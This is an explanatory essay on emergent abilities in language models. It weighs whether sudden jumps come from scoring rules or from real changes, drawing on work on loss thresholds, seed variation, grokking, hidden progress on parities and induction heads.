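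BIG-bench had published the LaMDA models' outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them directly. They selected tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This is the paper's most direct evidence on multiple-choice tests, but Berti and colleagues count only three tasks, and say that one of them, on matching Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a threshold on two other multiple-choice tests that remained under the Brier score.

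### Making jumps to order in image networks

If a scoring rule can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one deliberately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image-processing networks because they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities in such networks.

One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. The average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a metric, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, larger networks suddenly appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images.

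In the other experiments, researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters, and small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, to recognize handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images improved without a jump in both cases. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified a whole set of images correctly, the improvement became abrupt. A network that recognizes 90 per cent of single digits would get ten out of ten right only 35 per cent of the time, and one that recognizes 99 per cent would do so 90 per cent of the time. The formula pᴸ is well justified here because the test digits are unrelated to one another.

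These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce the typical curve of an emergent ability, but they can't show that it produced any particular curve in the literature. A sharp metric would also give a sharp curve if the network itself had changed abruptly, so we can't tell from the curve's shape alone whether the jump came from the network or the metric.

### When errors are not independent

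The tokens in the answer to an arithmetic problem depend on one another. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is false and that the error rate varies from token to token. They keep the approximation because it produces curves similar to the published ones.

The formula pᴸ assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. To the extent that a real model's errors occur together, the formula exaggerates how much of a jump the scoring rule can explain. If a model gets either every token of a sum right or every token wrong, and succeeds on 70 per cent of sums, then its accuracy is 70 per cent both per token and on whole answers of any length. A jump in its exact-match accuracy would be an equal jump in its probability of getting each token right. With independent errors, the same 70 per cent per token would give only 17 per cent accuracy on five-token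 answers.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that success on long outputs depends on a few decisive tokens. If only 3 tokens in a 20-token answer were uncertain, and the model had a 0.7 probability of getting each of them right, it would get the whole answer right 34 per cent of the time. The simple formula, which applies 0.7 to all 20 tokens, gives 0.08 per cent.

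Newer models also provide direct evidence. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran about 200,000 prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and on DeepSeek R1, all of which reason in writing before they answer. The eight tasks included addition, multiplication, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula for independent errors fits the results badly.

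They propose instead that small errors accumulate as the model processes the text, and that the answer goes wrong once the accumulated error passes a threshold. Their formula has two fitted numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r n²))

where n is the length of the task. With r at 0.001, accuracy is above 99.9 per cent at length 10, 92 per cent at length 20 and 46 per cent at length 40. Independent errors that gave the same 92 per cent at length 20 would give 96 per cent at length 10 and 84 per cent at length 40. Accuracy in the new formula stays near perfect for longer and then drops faster.

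Raju and Netrapalli varied the length of the task, not the size of the model, so their results are not about emergence. But their formula would also give a steep curve if larger models had steadily less noise. At length 40, accuracy would rise from 6 per cent to 46 to over 99 as the noise parameter r fell from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001. Smooth improvement can therefore produce a steep rise in the score even without independence, although the exact curve depends on it.

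The formula failed completely in one case, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fit once their prompt made the model follow a single method. A large model could likewise add by a method that a small one lacks, and then a smoothly falling error rate would poorly describe the difference between them.

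GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic fell roughly geometrically with length, which suggests that its errors were close enough to independent for the argument to work. Wei and colleagues offer further support from six emergent BIG-bench tasks, on which the loss improved among small models while the task scores stayed close to random. The claim that the probabilities do not jump therefore has reasonable support for a handful of tasks, though the gaps between model sizes leave some uncertainty. It has little direct support for PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which outsiders could not query at the time. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported jumps appear to be artefacts, and they allow that other abilities may really emerge abruptly.

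Wei has cited BIG-bench metrics that give partial credit and still rise sharply as evidence that the scoring rule doesn't create the jump, but a metric can give partial credit without being continuous. BLEU, a common score for translations, counts the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with a reference. A three-word translation identical to its reference can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU changed sharply with small changes in the error rate per token. A jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the model's probabilities. A kink in the loss, which Wei reports for a task on converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, is much stronger evidence.

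### Whether the jump matters anyway

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some abilities improve smoothly under another metric, but his main reply is that this does not make their emergence insignificant. He argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and a scheme for giving them partial credit would be arbitrary.

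This argument is convincing for sums and other tasks where a nearly correct result is worthless. It is less convincing for translation or summarizing, where an imperfect answer can still be very useful. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people want, and they know of no research on whether people's own judgements of quality have thresholds.

Even when only a fully correct answer is useful, exact match on a single attempt can understate what a model can do. A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of its attempts at a task has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. The model with a 0.7 chance of getting each token right would probably score zero on a 100-question test, but could expect about eight correct 20-token answers in 10,000 attempts. A user who is willing to make many attempts and can check the results could therefore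 use the ability well before the score jumps.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in a post for Windows on Theory, compares the models to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Her jumps get higher continuously with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose the height of her jumps has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. At an average of 90 centimetres she clears the hurdle about 2 per cent of the time, at 100 centimetres half the time, and at 110 centimetres about 98 per cent of the time. Her average height and her success rate are both accurate measurements, and which one matters depends on whether she has to get over a hurdle.

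Barak thinks that much real work has hurdles of this kind, especially work that involves reasoning. In a long chain of reasoning, a single mistake can make every later step wrong. A model that makes an error on 5 per cent of steps completes a 100-step task without a mistake 0.6 per cent of the time. At an error rate of 1 per cent it does so 37 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues use this multiplication to explain away a jump in test scores, but Barak sees it as a reason to expect jumps in what models can accomplish.

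His argument is weaker where a model can notice and correct a mistake, because then it doesn't need to get every step right the first time. But it does show that a jump caused by the scoring rule can still be important, since sometimes the rule is harsh because the task is. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments don't support the claim that the jump is unimportant, because they test how scores change with scale, not how useful the models are.

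### Smooth is not the same as predictable

The hurdle comparison also suggests how someone might predict a jump in scores. A coach who tracks the height of the athlete's jumps can estimate when she will clear one metre. To do the same for a language model, a forecaster needs a quantity that improves smoothly and must know how that quantity relates to success at the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous scores for this purpose, and large test sets for anyone who prefers all-or-nothing scores. They describe the rescored improvements as predictable, but the predictions they tested were about the effects of changing the metric, the number of questions or the length of the answer. They did not set aside the largest model and forecast its accuracy from the smaller ones. Anyone can straighten a steadily rising curve by choosing the vertical scale after seeing the data, so a smooth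 curve in hindsight doesn't prove that a forecast would have worked.

Wei would regard a smooth metric as very significant if it made an emergent score predictable, but at the time of his reply he had seen no substantial evidence of that. His own group's measurements of loss had shown improvement among small models, but the group could not use them to work out the scale at which the task scores would rise. He contrasts GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which could be predicted from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, with behaviours that he says nobody could predict even from models with half the compute.

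The steepness that creates the jump also magnifies errors in the forecast. If a forecaster expects a model to get each token right with probability 0.95, they will predict 36 per cent accuracy on 20-token answers. If the true probability is 0.93, accuracy will be 23 per cent, 13 points below the forecast, and if it is 0.97, accuracy will be 54 per cent, 18 points above it.

Multiple-choice scoring can also make performance harder to predict from training compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families on widely used multiple-choice tests and calculated how closely various scores followed compute on each question. On a test of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of the questions.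 Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options reduced that share to 40 per cent. Switching to the Brier score made almost no further difference, and using accuracy lowered the share further.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. A forecaster who knows only how the probability of the correct answer will grow can't tell these cases apart, and the fluctuations among the wrong options don't cancel out over many questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics such as the Brier score are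 not enough to restore predictability. This limits what we can conclude from the LaMDA experiment, in which the Brier score removed the jumps.

The 2023 paper thus supports only a limited claim about prediction. Performance may be improving with scale even when small models all score zero, and a better measurement may detect that improvement early. The paper does not show how to use this early signal to predict the scale at which a model will succeed.

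Barak doubts that a solution would cover the tasks people care about most. When the task is adding numbers, anyone can list the digits that have to be right and measure the model's performance on each. But for many real tasks, we may not know how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. A developer might then forecast the loss of its next model precisely and still not know which tasks the model could do that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

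## Abilities that stay abrupt under continuous scores

Some abilities still appear abruptly when researchers use continuous scores. Part of the early evidence came from plotting test scores against loss instead of model size. Two models trained with the same compute can reach different losses, depending on how the developer divided that compute between parameters and data, so loss measures more directly how much a model has learned.

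### Test scores plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave the copies 12 tests. On each test, the scores of all three models fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against loss, so a small model late in training did as well as a large one early in training if their losses were equal. On most tests, the three models' scores followed separate curves when plotted against compute.

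Scores on eight of the tests improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

The curves bend at a loss of 2.2, and the scores climb gradually from there. If these models followed the scaling exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for parameters, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 would take about 3.5 times as many parameters, or more if the loss approaches a floor above zero. The abilities still count as emergent, but their rise is not especially sharp.

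Du and colleagues then checked MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability of the correct answer stayed flat until loss fell to the level where accuracy began to rise, and then it rose too. The Brier score was harder to interpret because it also improved before that point.

This version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all four options. Without knowing anything about the questions, a model that always puts its whole probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by losing a preference for one letter, and only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge. The models did no better than 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold.

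In the LaMDA experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores had been divided by the number of answer options. If so, random guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smaller models would then have improved smoothly while still doing no better than random guessing. This casts doubt on the experiment but doesn't refute it, because it depends on a guess about how the scores were calculated.

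The probability of the correct answer, considered alone, has the same problem. A model can learn what answers to a type of question look like, and so assign more probability to both the right and wrong options, without getting better at choosing between them.

The evidence for a threshold is narrower than the four tests suggest. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, so its flat stretch could still come from the scoring rule. The training loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer. They also warn that further thresholds may not exist at larger scales.

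A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and then improved steadily. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and accuracy rises from 25 to 35 per cent on the easy ones and falls from 25 to 15 per cent on the hard ones. The average stays at 25 per cent. A threshold would then appear in the average where the two trends stop cancelling, even if neither group of questions has one there.

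### How far loss determines ability

More recent work supports using loss to compare models, but not a universal threshold. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, hold that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as their training data come from the same corpus. They take this largely from earlier research and illustrate it with models of 4 million to 268 million parameters on multiple-choice tests. On each test, models of different sizes and designs fall along one curve, sometimes noisily. The curve's shape "varies wildly across tasks", and on some tasks a lower loss can go with a worse score.

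The part of a curve that matters for a developer's next model might lie beyond every model trained so far. Models with up to 268 million parameters are also too weak to test whether the MMLU threshold is real.

Lourie and colleagues kept the random seeds fixed in these experiments, so their results can't show whether two runs with the same design, the same data and nearly the same loss might end up with different abilities.

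### Hundreds of runs that differ only in their seed

Zhao and colleagues tested this by training hundreds of small transformers on two tasks. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write every number from 5 to 9. In the addition task, it adds long numbers and writes the answer backwards, with hints that mark each digit's position. The researchers trained the models on counting sequences of length 30 or less and tested them at length 60. For addition, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested at 40. A model could succeed only by learning a procedure that also worked at lengths beyond those in its training.

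At each model size, the researchers trained 250 models on counting and 200 on addition. They varied the size by changing either the number of layers, which are successive stages of processing, or the number of attention heads in each layer, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

At many model sizes, the accuracies formed two clusters, one high and one low. The researchers also plotted a curve across model sizes for each seed. Some of these curves jumped and others rose steadily, although all the models for a task had the same training data and settings.

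A gradual change can produce such a jump. Suppose, for example, that successful runs get 80 per cent of additions right, failed runs get none right, and the share of successful runs rises with model size.

| Model size | Successful runs | Most common accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0% | 24% |
| Medium | 45% | 0% | 36% |
| Large | 55% | 80% | 44% |
| Very large | 70% | 80% | 56% |

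The most common result jumps from 0 to 80 per cent between the medium and large models, while the share of models that succeed rises by only ten percentage points. Someone who trained one model of each size would have a 39 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. About half the time, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

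The real results on addition followed this pattern. The most common accuracy rose steeply at a certain size, while the share of runs with an accuracy above 20 per cent, and the average accuracy of those runs, improved gradually except in the step from two layers to three.

Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in models with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in models with six layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common result jumped only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum. Counting also had a minimum, since every one-layer model failed at length 60, however many heads it had, despite near-perfect accuracy at length 30.

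On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the researchers added heads, but the average among successful runs kept improving. The overall average fell only because runs became less likely to succeed. A decline in the average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models perform worse when they do learn the task.

### Whether the scoring rule creates the clusters

These accuracies come from exact match, so the scoring rule might have pushed the runs into two groups. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated a continuous error score:

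error = average over the test sequences of the largest loss on any token in the sequence

They used the largest loss because a single bad token can ruin an answer while barely affecting the average. Suppose a model gives 39 tokens of a 40-token answer a probability of 0.99 each and the other a probability of 0.05. The average loss is only 0.08, but the model gets the full answer right only about 3 per cent of the time. The largest loss is 3.0, which reflects the failure. It is also continuous, because a small change in the probabilities changes it only slightly.

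The runs still formed clusters under this score, though more clearly for addition than for counting, where the failed runs were more spread out. The scoring rule alone therefore can't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. Schaeffer and colleagues explain how a steady improvement in one model's probabilities becomes a steep rise in accuracy, but here the probabilities themselves differed greatly between models of the same size.

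An experiment on English grammar suggests that the clusters may consist of models that follow different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models per condition to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", the main clause's auxiliary verb, but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". All the statement-and-question pairs in training fitted both rules. In the main comparison of sizes, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on sentences that separated the rules, which suggests that they applied neither consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent, with most scoring 100 per cent and a few scoring 0.

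### Larger language models

For larger language models, Zhao and colleagues used a method that needs less compute than repeated full training. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, and reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions, and repeated this with 80 different sets of random values for each mixture.

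| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Result across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

Guessing on MMLU gives 25 per cent, so a score near zero means that the model failed to choose a valid option. The models in the upper cluster of the 10 per cent condition had learned to answer in the right format, and some had also recovered part of their former knowledge. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no such split at 10 per cent, and its runs consistently scored around chance or above.

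The clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster in the 10 per cent condition. Groups among the weakest models were visible in this loss but not in accuracy, because those models all scored about zero. The loss on ordinary training text, by contrast, formed one smooth group across 80 runs. Runs with similar loss on that text could therefore differ in whether they could take the test. This is compatible with Lourie and colleagues' position if a given loss fixes the range and odds of a model's abilities but not the outcome of each run.

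The experiment has serious limits as a stand-in for full training. All the runs started from the same trained model, with nearly all of its original parameters intact. They therefore measure how reliably a damaged model relearns a skill, which may differ from how reliably a new model acquires it. The main comparison also varied the amount of practice on the test rather than the size of the model, and the experiment included only two model sizes.

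The split was also mostly about answer format. Zhao and colleagues think scores on MMLU jump mainly because models learn the format. This seems to conflict with the results of Du and colleagues, whose models improved from the start on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with a similar prompt. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU has harder questions. Both explanations could be partly right, but learning to name an option is a much smaller gain than learning law or medicine.

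Better evidence on ordinary training comes from Pythia, a family of openly available language models with several complete training runs at each size. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, researchers at New York University tested ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each model had to continue a sequence that had already appeared in its prompt. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned to do this, but all ten succeeded at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million. The main measurement used a single prompt, though the researchers report similar findings with more. Ten successes also don't rule out occasional failures. If each run had a one-in-four chance of failing, all ten would still succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

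Chance may matter less for other abilities. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) concerns attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Across six training set-ups with three seeds each, the point in training at which these heads appeared varied little, though three seeds are too few to detect an occasional failure.

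### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

A model cannot succeed at a task that its design rules out, however the task is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies a task in which the model must follow a chain of links. Given "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", it must trace c to b, b to a, and a to 3. Muşat proved, under two simplifying assumptions, that a transformer needs at least log₃(2D) layers to follow D links.

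If a position in the text can draw information only from positions with which it already shares some, and then receives everything stored there, each layer can at most triple the number of tokens whose information has reached the end of the text. To find the answer, the model has to collect the information from every token in the chain. Five links contain ten tokens, so they require at least log₃(10) layers, or about 2.1, and two layers are too few. Three layers might be enough for up to 13 links.

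Muşat considers this a very strong counterargument to the claim that the scoring produces emergence. He is right in principle, because a model with too few layers would fail under any score that requires the final answer. Such a limit could also be a simple reason why small models lack some abilities that large models have.

The formula explains very little about the jumps in large models, however. The smallest of the three main models that Du and colleagues trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, already has 24 layers, for which the formula allows chains of up to 141 billion links. No realistic test has chains that long, so the formula can't explain why a model with 24 layers should fail where one with 58 succeeds. Real models probably need more layers than the formula implies, since the proof ignores limits on how much information a model can store and how well it can learn, but we can't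 use the formula to calculate how many more. A model that writes down each link before following the next also avoids much of the difficulty, because it has to follow only one link at a time.

Muşat's own experiments suggest that the training signal can matter more than depth. He trained 64 transformers with one to eight layers to give only the last item in a three-link chain, and all of them failed, including those with far more layers than the formula requires. Models trained to give every item along the way could learn five-link chains, and more layers helped with the later items. These models always learned the earlier items first. A large language model might therefore lack an ability because its training text lacks suitable easier examples, even when the model has plenty of layers.

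### What "continuous" means when each run succeeds or fails

In the addition experiments, the odds of success changed smoothly over most sizes, while individual models tended to score in either the high or the low cluster. Whether progress was continuous therefore depends on whether one means the odds or the individual scores. The average over many runs is useful to a researcher who can train many models, but a developer that trains its largest model once gets a single outcome. In the invented example, moving from the medium to the large model raises the expected accuracy by eight points, but the developer's model still scores either 0 or 80 per cent.

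The odds also affect when an ability first appears in any model. If each training run at a certain size had a 10 per cent chance of producing the ability, and ten developers each trained one model independently, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one model had it. The ability would then exist at a size where most models lacked it, possibly without any earlier model having had a weaker version. Progress on that ability would not be continuous in the sense used for takeoff, even though the odds had risen smoothly.

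We do not know how often this happens in the largest models. In both the Qwen and Pythia experiments, larger models succeeded more reliably, so chance may matter little for abilities that are easy for a model of a given size. With harder abilities, some runs may still succeed while others fail. In that case, a safety test that finds no dangerous ability in one model would be weak evidence that other models of the same size lack it. If 30 per cent of runs acquired the ability, a test of a single model would find it absent 70 per cent of the time, and a rival developer could train a model with similar data, size and loss that had it.

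## Sudden transitions within a single training run

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing finished models. Abilities can also appear abruptly while a single model trains, with its size and data fixed. These cases are easier to study because researchers can save copies of the model during training and check whether anything inside it was changing before the score rose.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described an effect they found in small transformers at OpenAI and named it grokking. They trained networks with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97. Numbers modulo 97 run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The network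 received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn what 49 meant only from the equations that contained it.

Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half of the full table's 9,312 equations and tested it on the rest. The network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. Its accuracy on the test equations stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only near 1 million. Its test loss got worse between step 100 and roughly step 100,000. Anyone who looked at the network during that period would have concluded that it had memorized the training equations and learned nothing general.

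This rise began at about 100,000 steps and ended near 1 million. It looks sudden on a logarithmic time axis, but on a linear axis it could have taken up as much as nine tenths of the run. This run is better evidence that generalization can come late than that it comes quickly.

The delay is longer when there is less training data. When Power and colleagues trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table for another task, combining permutations of five objects, each percentage point less data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent would make training take five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together. On some operations, including x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

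Weight decay also affects generalization. It pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero. On the permutation task, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalize, compared with most other settings. Power and colleagues didn't use it in the million-step division run because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin.

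### How a network adds modulo 113

Power and colleagues did not establish what the network was doing during the long delay before it generalized. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by reverse-engineering a similar network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorized those pairs early and generalized to the others after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

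The finished network adds by rotation. Imagine a clock face with 113 positions, where moving the hand forward by a and then by b leaves it pointing at a + b. A full turn brings the hand back to its starting point, which takes care of the wrapping. The network does this as follows:

1. It converts each number into an angle, so that a becomes wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine.
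2. It combines the two numbers using standard identities such as cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct.
4. It adds up these values over several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not have separated the answers clearly. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1, but an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 positions is almost a full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

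Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting nearly everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence that the network used the rotations, since a pattern that merely accompanied the calculation would not have had these effects.

### What changed before the test score did

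After working out the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a visible jump and help explain it. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and measured how well it did. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured performance on the training pairs. A network that had memorized the pairs should do nearly as well without the frequencies, while one that relied on rotation should do much worse.

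| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network built its rotation circuit for addition over about 8,000 epochs, during which its training and test losses hardly changed. Once the circuit worked, weight decay favoured it over memorization because it needs smaller weights to do the same job. The test loss dropped only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. On this account, those answers had been interfering with the circuit's answers to pairs the network had not seen in training.

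The scoring rule can't explain this jump, because the test loss, which is continuous, also dropped suddenly. The progress measures revealed the earlier change because they isolated one mechanism from the rest of the network. They were not perfectly smooth either, and the restricted loss changed course when the test loss began to drop.

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other technique that discourages memorization. Power and colleagues' division run seems to conflict with this result, but it lasted 25 times as many steps as Nanda and colleagues' standard run. It also used small batches of examples, which add noise to the updates, and Power and colleagues found that noise can help generalization. Weight decay therefore helps explain grokking in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, but late generalization does not always require it.

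According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues treated memorization and generalization as competing circuits that differ in efficiency under weight decay. From this they predicted, and then observed, that some networks would lose their general solution after learning it and others would grok only partly.

Grokking also occurs outside modular arithmetic, though researchers often have to induce it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the mathematical tasks where it was first seen. They trace it to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only within a middle range, so a network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data long before it generalizes. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond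 Neural Networks*, found the effect even in linear regression. A long plateau is not evidence that generalization will follow, however, since *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports transformers that reached about 98 per cent on familiar kinds of sums but stayed at zero on the held-out kinds despite prolonged training.

### Hidden progress on parities

Memorization accounts for the delay in grokking, but a sharp drop in loss doesn't require it. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, and both fell sharply partway through training. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a similar drop on a task where the network received new examples at every step and so had nothing to memorize.

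Each example was a string of inputs, each either +1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of a few of them, which the network had to identify. If 3 of 50 inputs matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. Finding only part of the set doesn't improve accuracy, because the product of two of the three relevant inputs matches the correct answer only half the time.

With almost every kind of network, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. Barak and colleagues found that the relevant inputs can have a slightly stronger effect on the weights from the first step, and that training amplifies this small difference. A random search for the relevant inputs would sometimes succeed near the start, but they saw no such early successes in a million trials. The largest change in any weight since the start rose gradually while the loss was flat, and it behaved differently when the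 network trained on pure noise.

The mathematics is easiest to follow in an idealized network that they analysed. It multiplies together several weighted sums, each over a separate group of inputs containing one relevant input. With three groups and every weight starting at 1, the weight w on each relevant input grows according to

dw/dt = w²

while the other weights stay at 1. The solution is w = 1/(1 − t), if we measure time so that training ends at t = 1. Suppose each group has 10,000 inputs. The irrelevant ones then add up to noise with a typical size of 100, and the network's answers are little better than chance until the relevant weight approaches that size.

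| Share of training time elapsed | Weight on each relevant input | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.0% |
| 97% | 33 | 49.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 6.5% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0% |

Barak and colleagues proved more generally that the share of time such a network spends with an error of at least 49 per cent approaches 100 per cent as the number of inputs grows.

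The weight grows continuously from the start, but its growth accelerates. Halfway through, it has risen from 1 to 2, and a straight-line extrapolation would put it at 3 by the end, far too low to solve the task. Even someone tracking the right quantity would have needed the equation to forecast the jump. The plateau also depends on the network's design. In two of the wider designs that Barak and colleagues tried, the error on the same task fell steadily from the start.

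### Induction heads

The clearest example of a sudden transition in language models is in their ability to use earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to induction heads, which copy from earlier text in two steps and normally require two layers. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursleys", split into the tokens "Durs" and "leys". A head in an earlier layer attaches to each token a record of the one before it, so "leys" carries the information that "Durs" preceded it. When "Durs" appears again, a head in a later layer attends to the token with the matching record, "leys", and raises the probability that "leys" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

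Olsson and colleagues measured how much earlier text helped by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there, in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same period.

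The change is large enough to show up in the overall loss, which briefly falls faster and leaves a small bump in the curve. All-or-nothing scoring can't have produced the bump, because the loss is a continuous score averaged over many thousands of tokens. The models got better at predicting repeated sequences and worse where a repetition was broken. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", for example, they gave the first "Mrs Potter" a lower probability than before.

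The fact that induction heads formed at the same time as the jump doesn't establish that they caused it. The models may have learned at that moment to pass information between layers, which could have produced both induction heads and other mechanisms that use earlier text. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the models' design so that a single layer could combine information about a token and its predecessor. One-layer models, which had never shown the jump, now improved at using earlier text, and models with more layers improved sooner than before.

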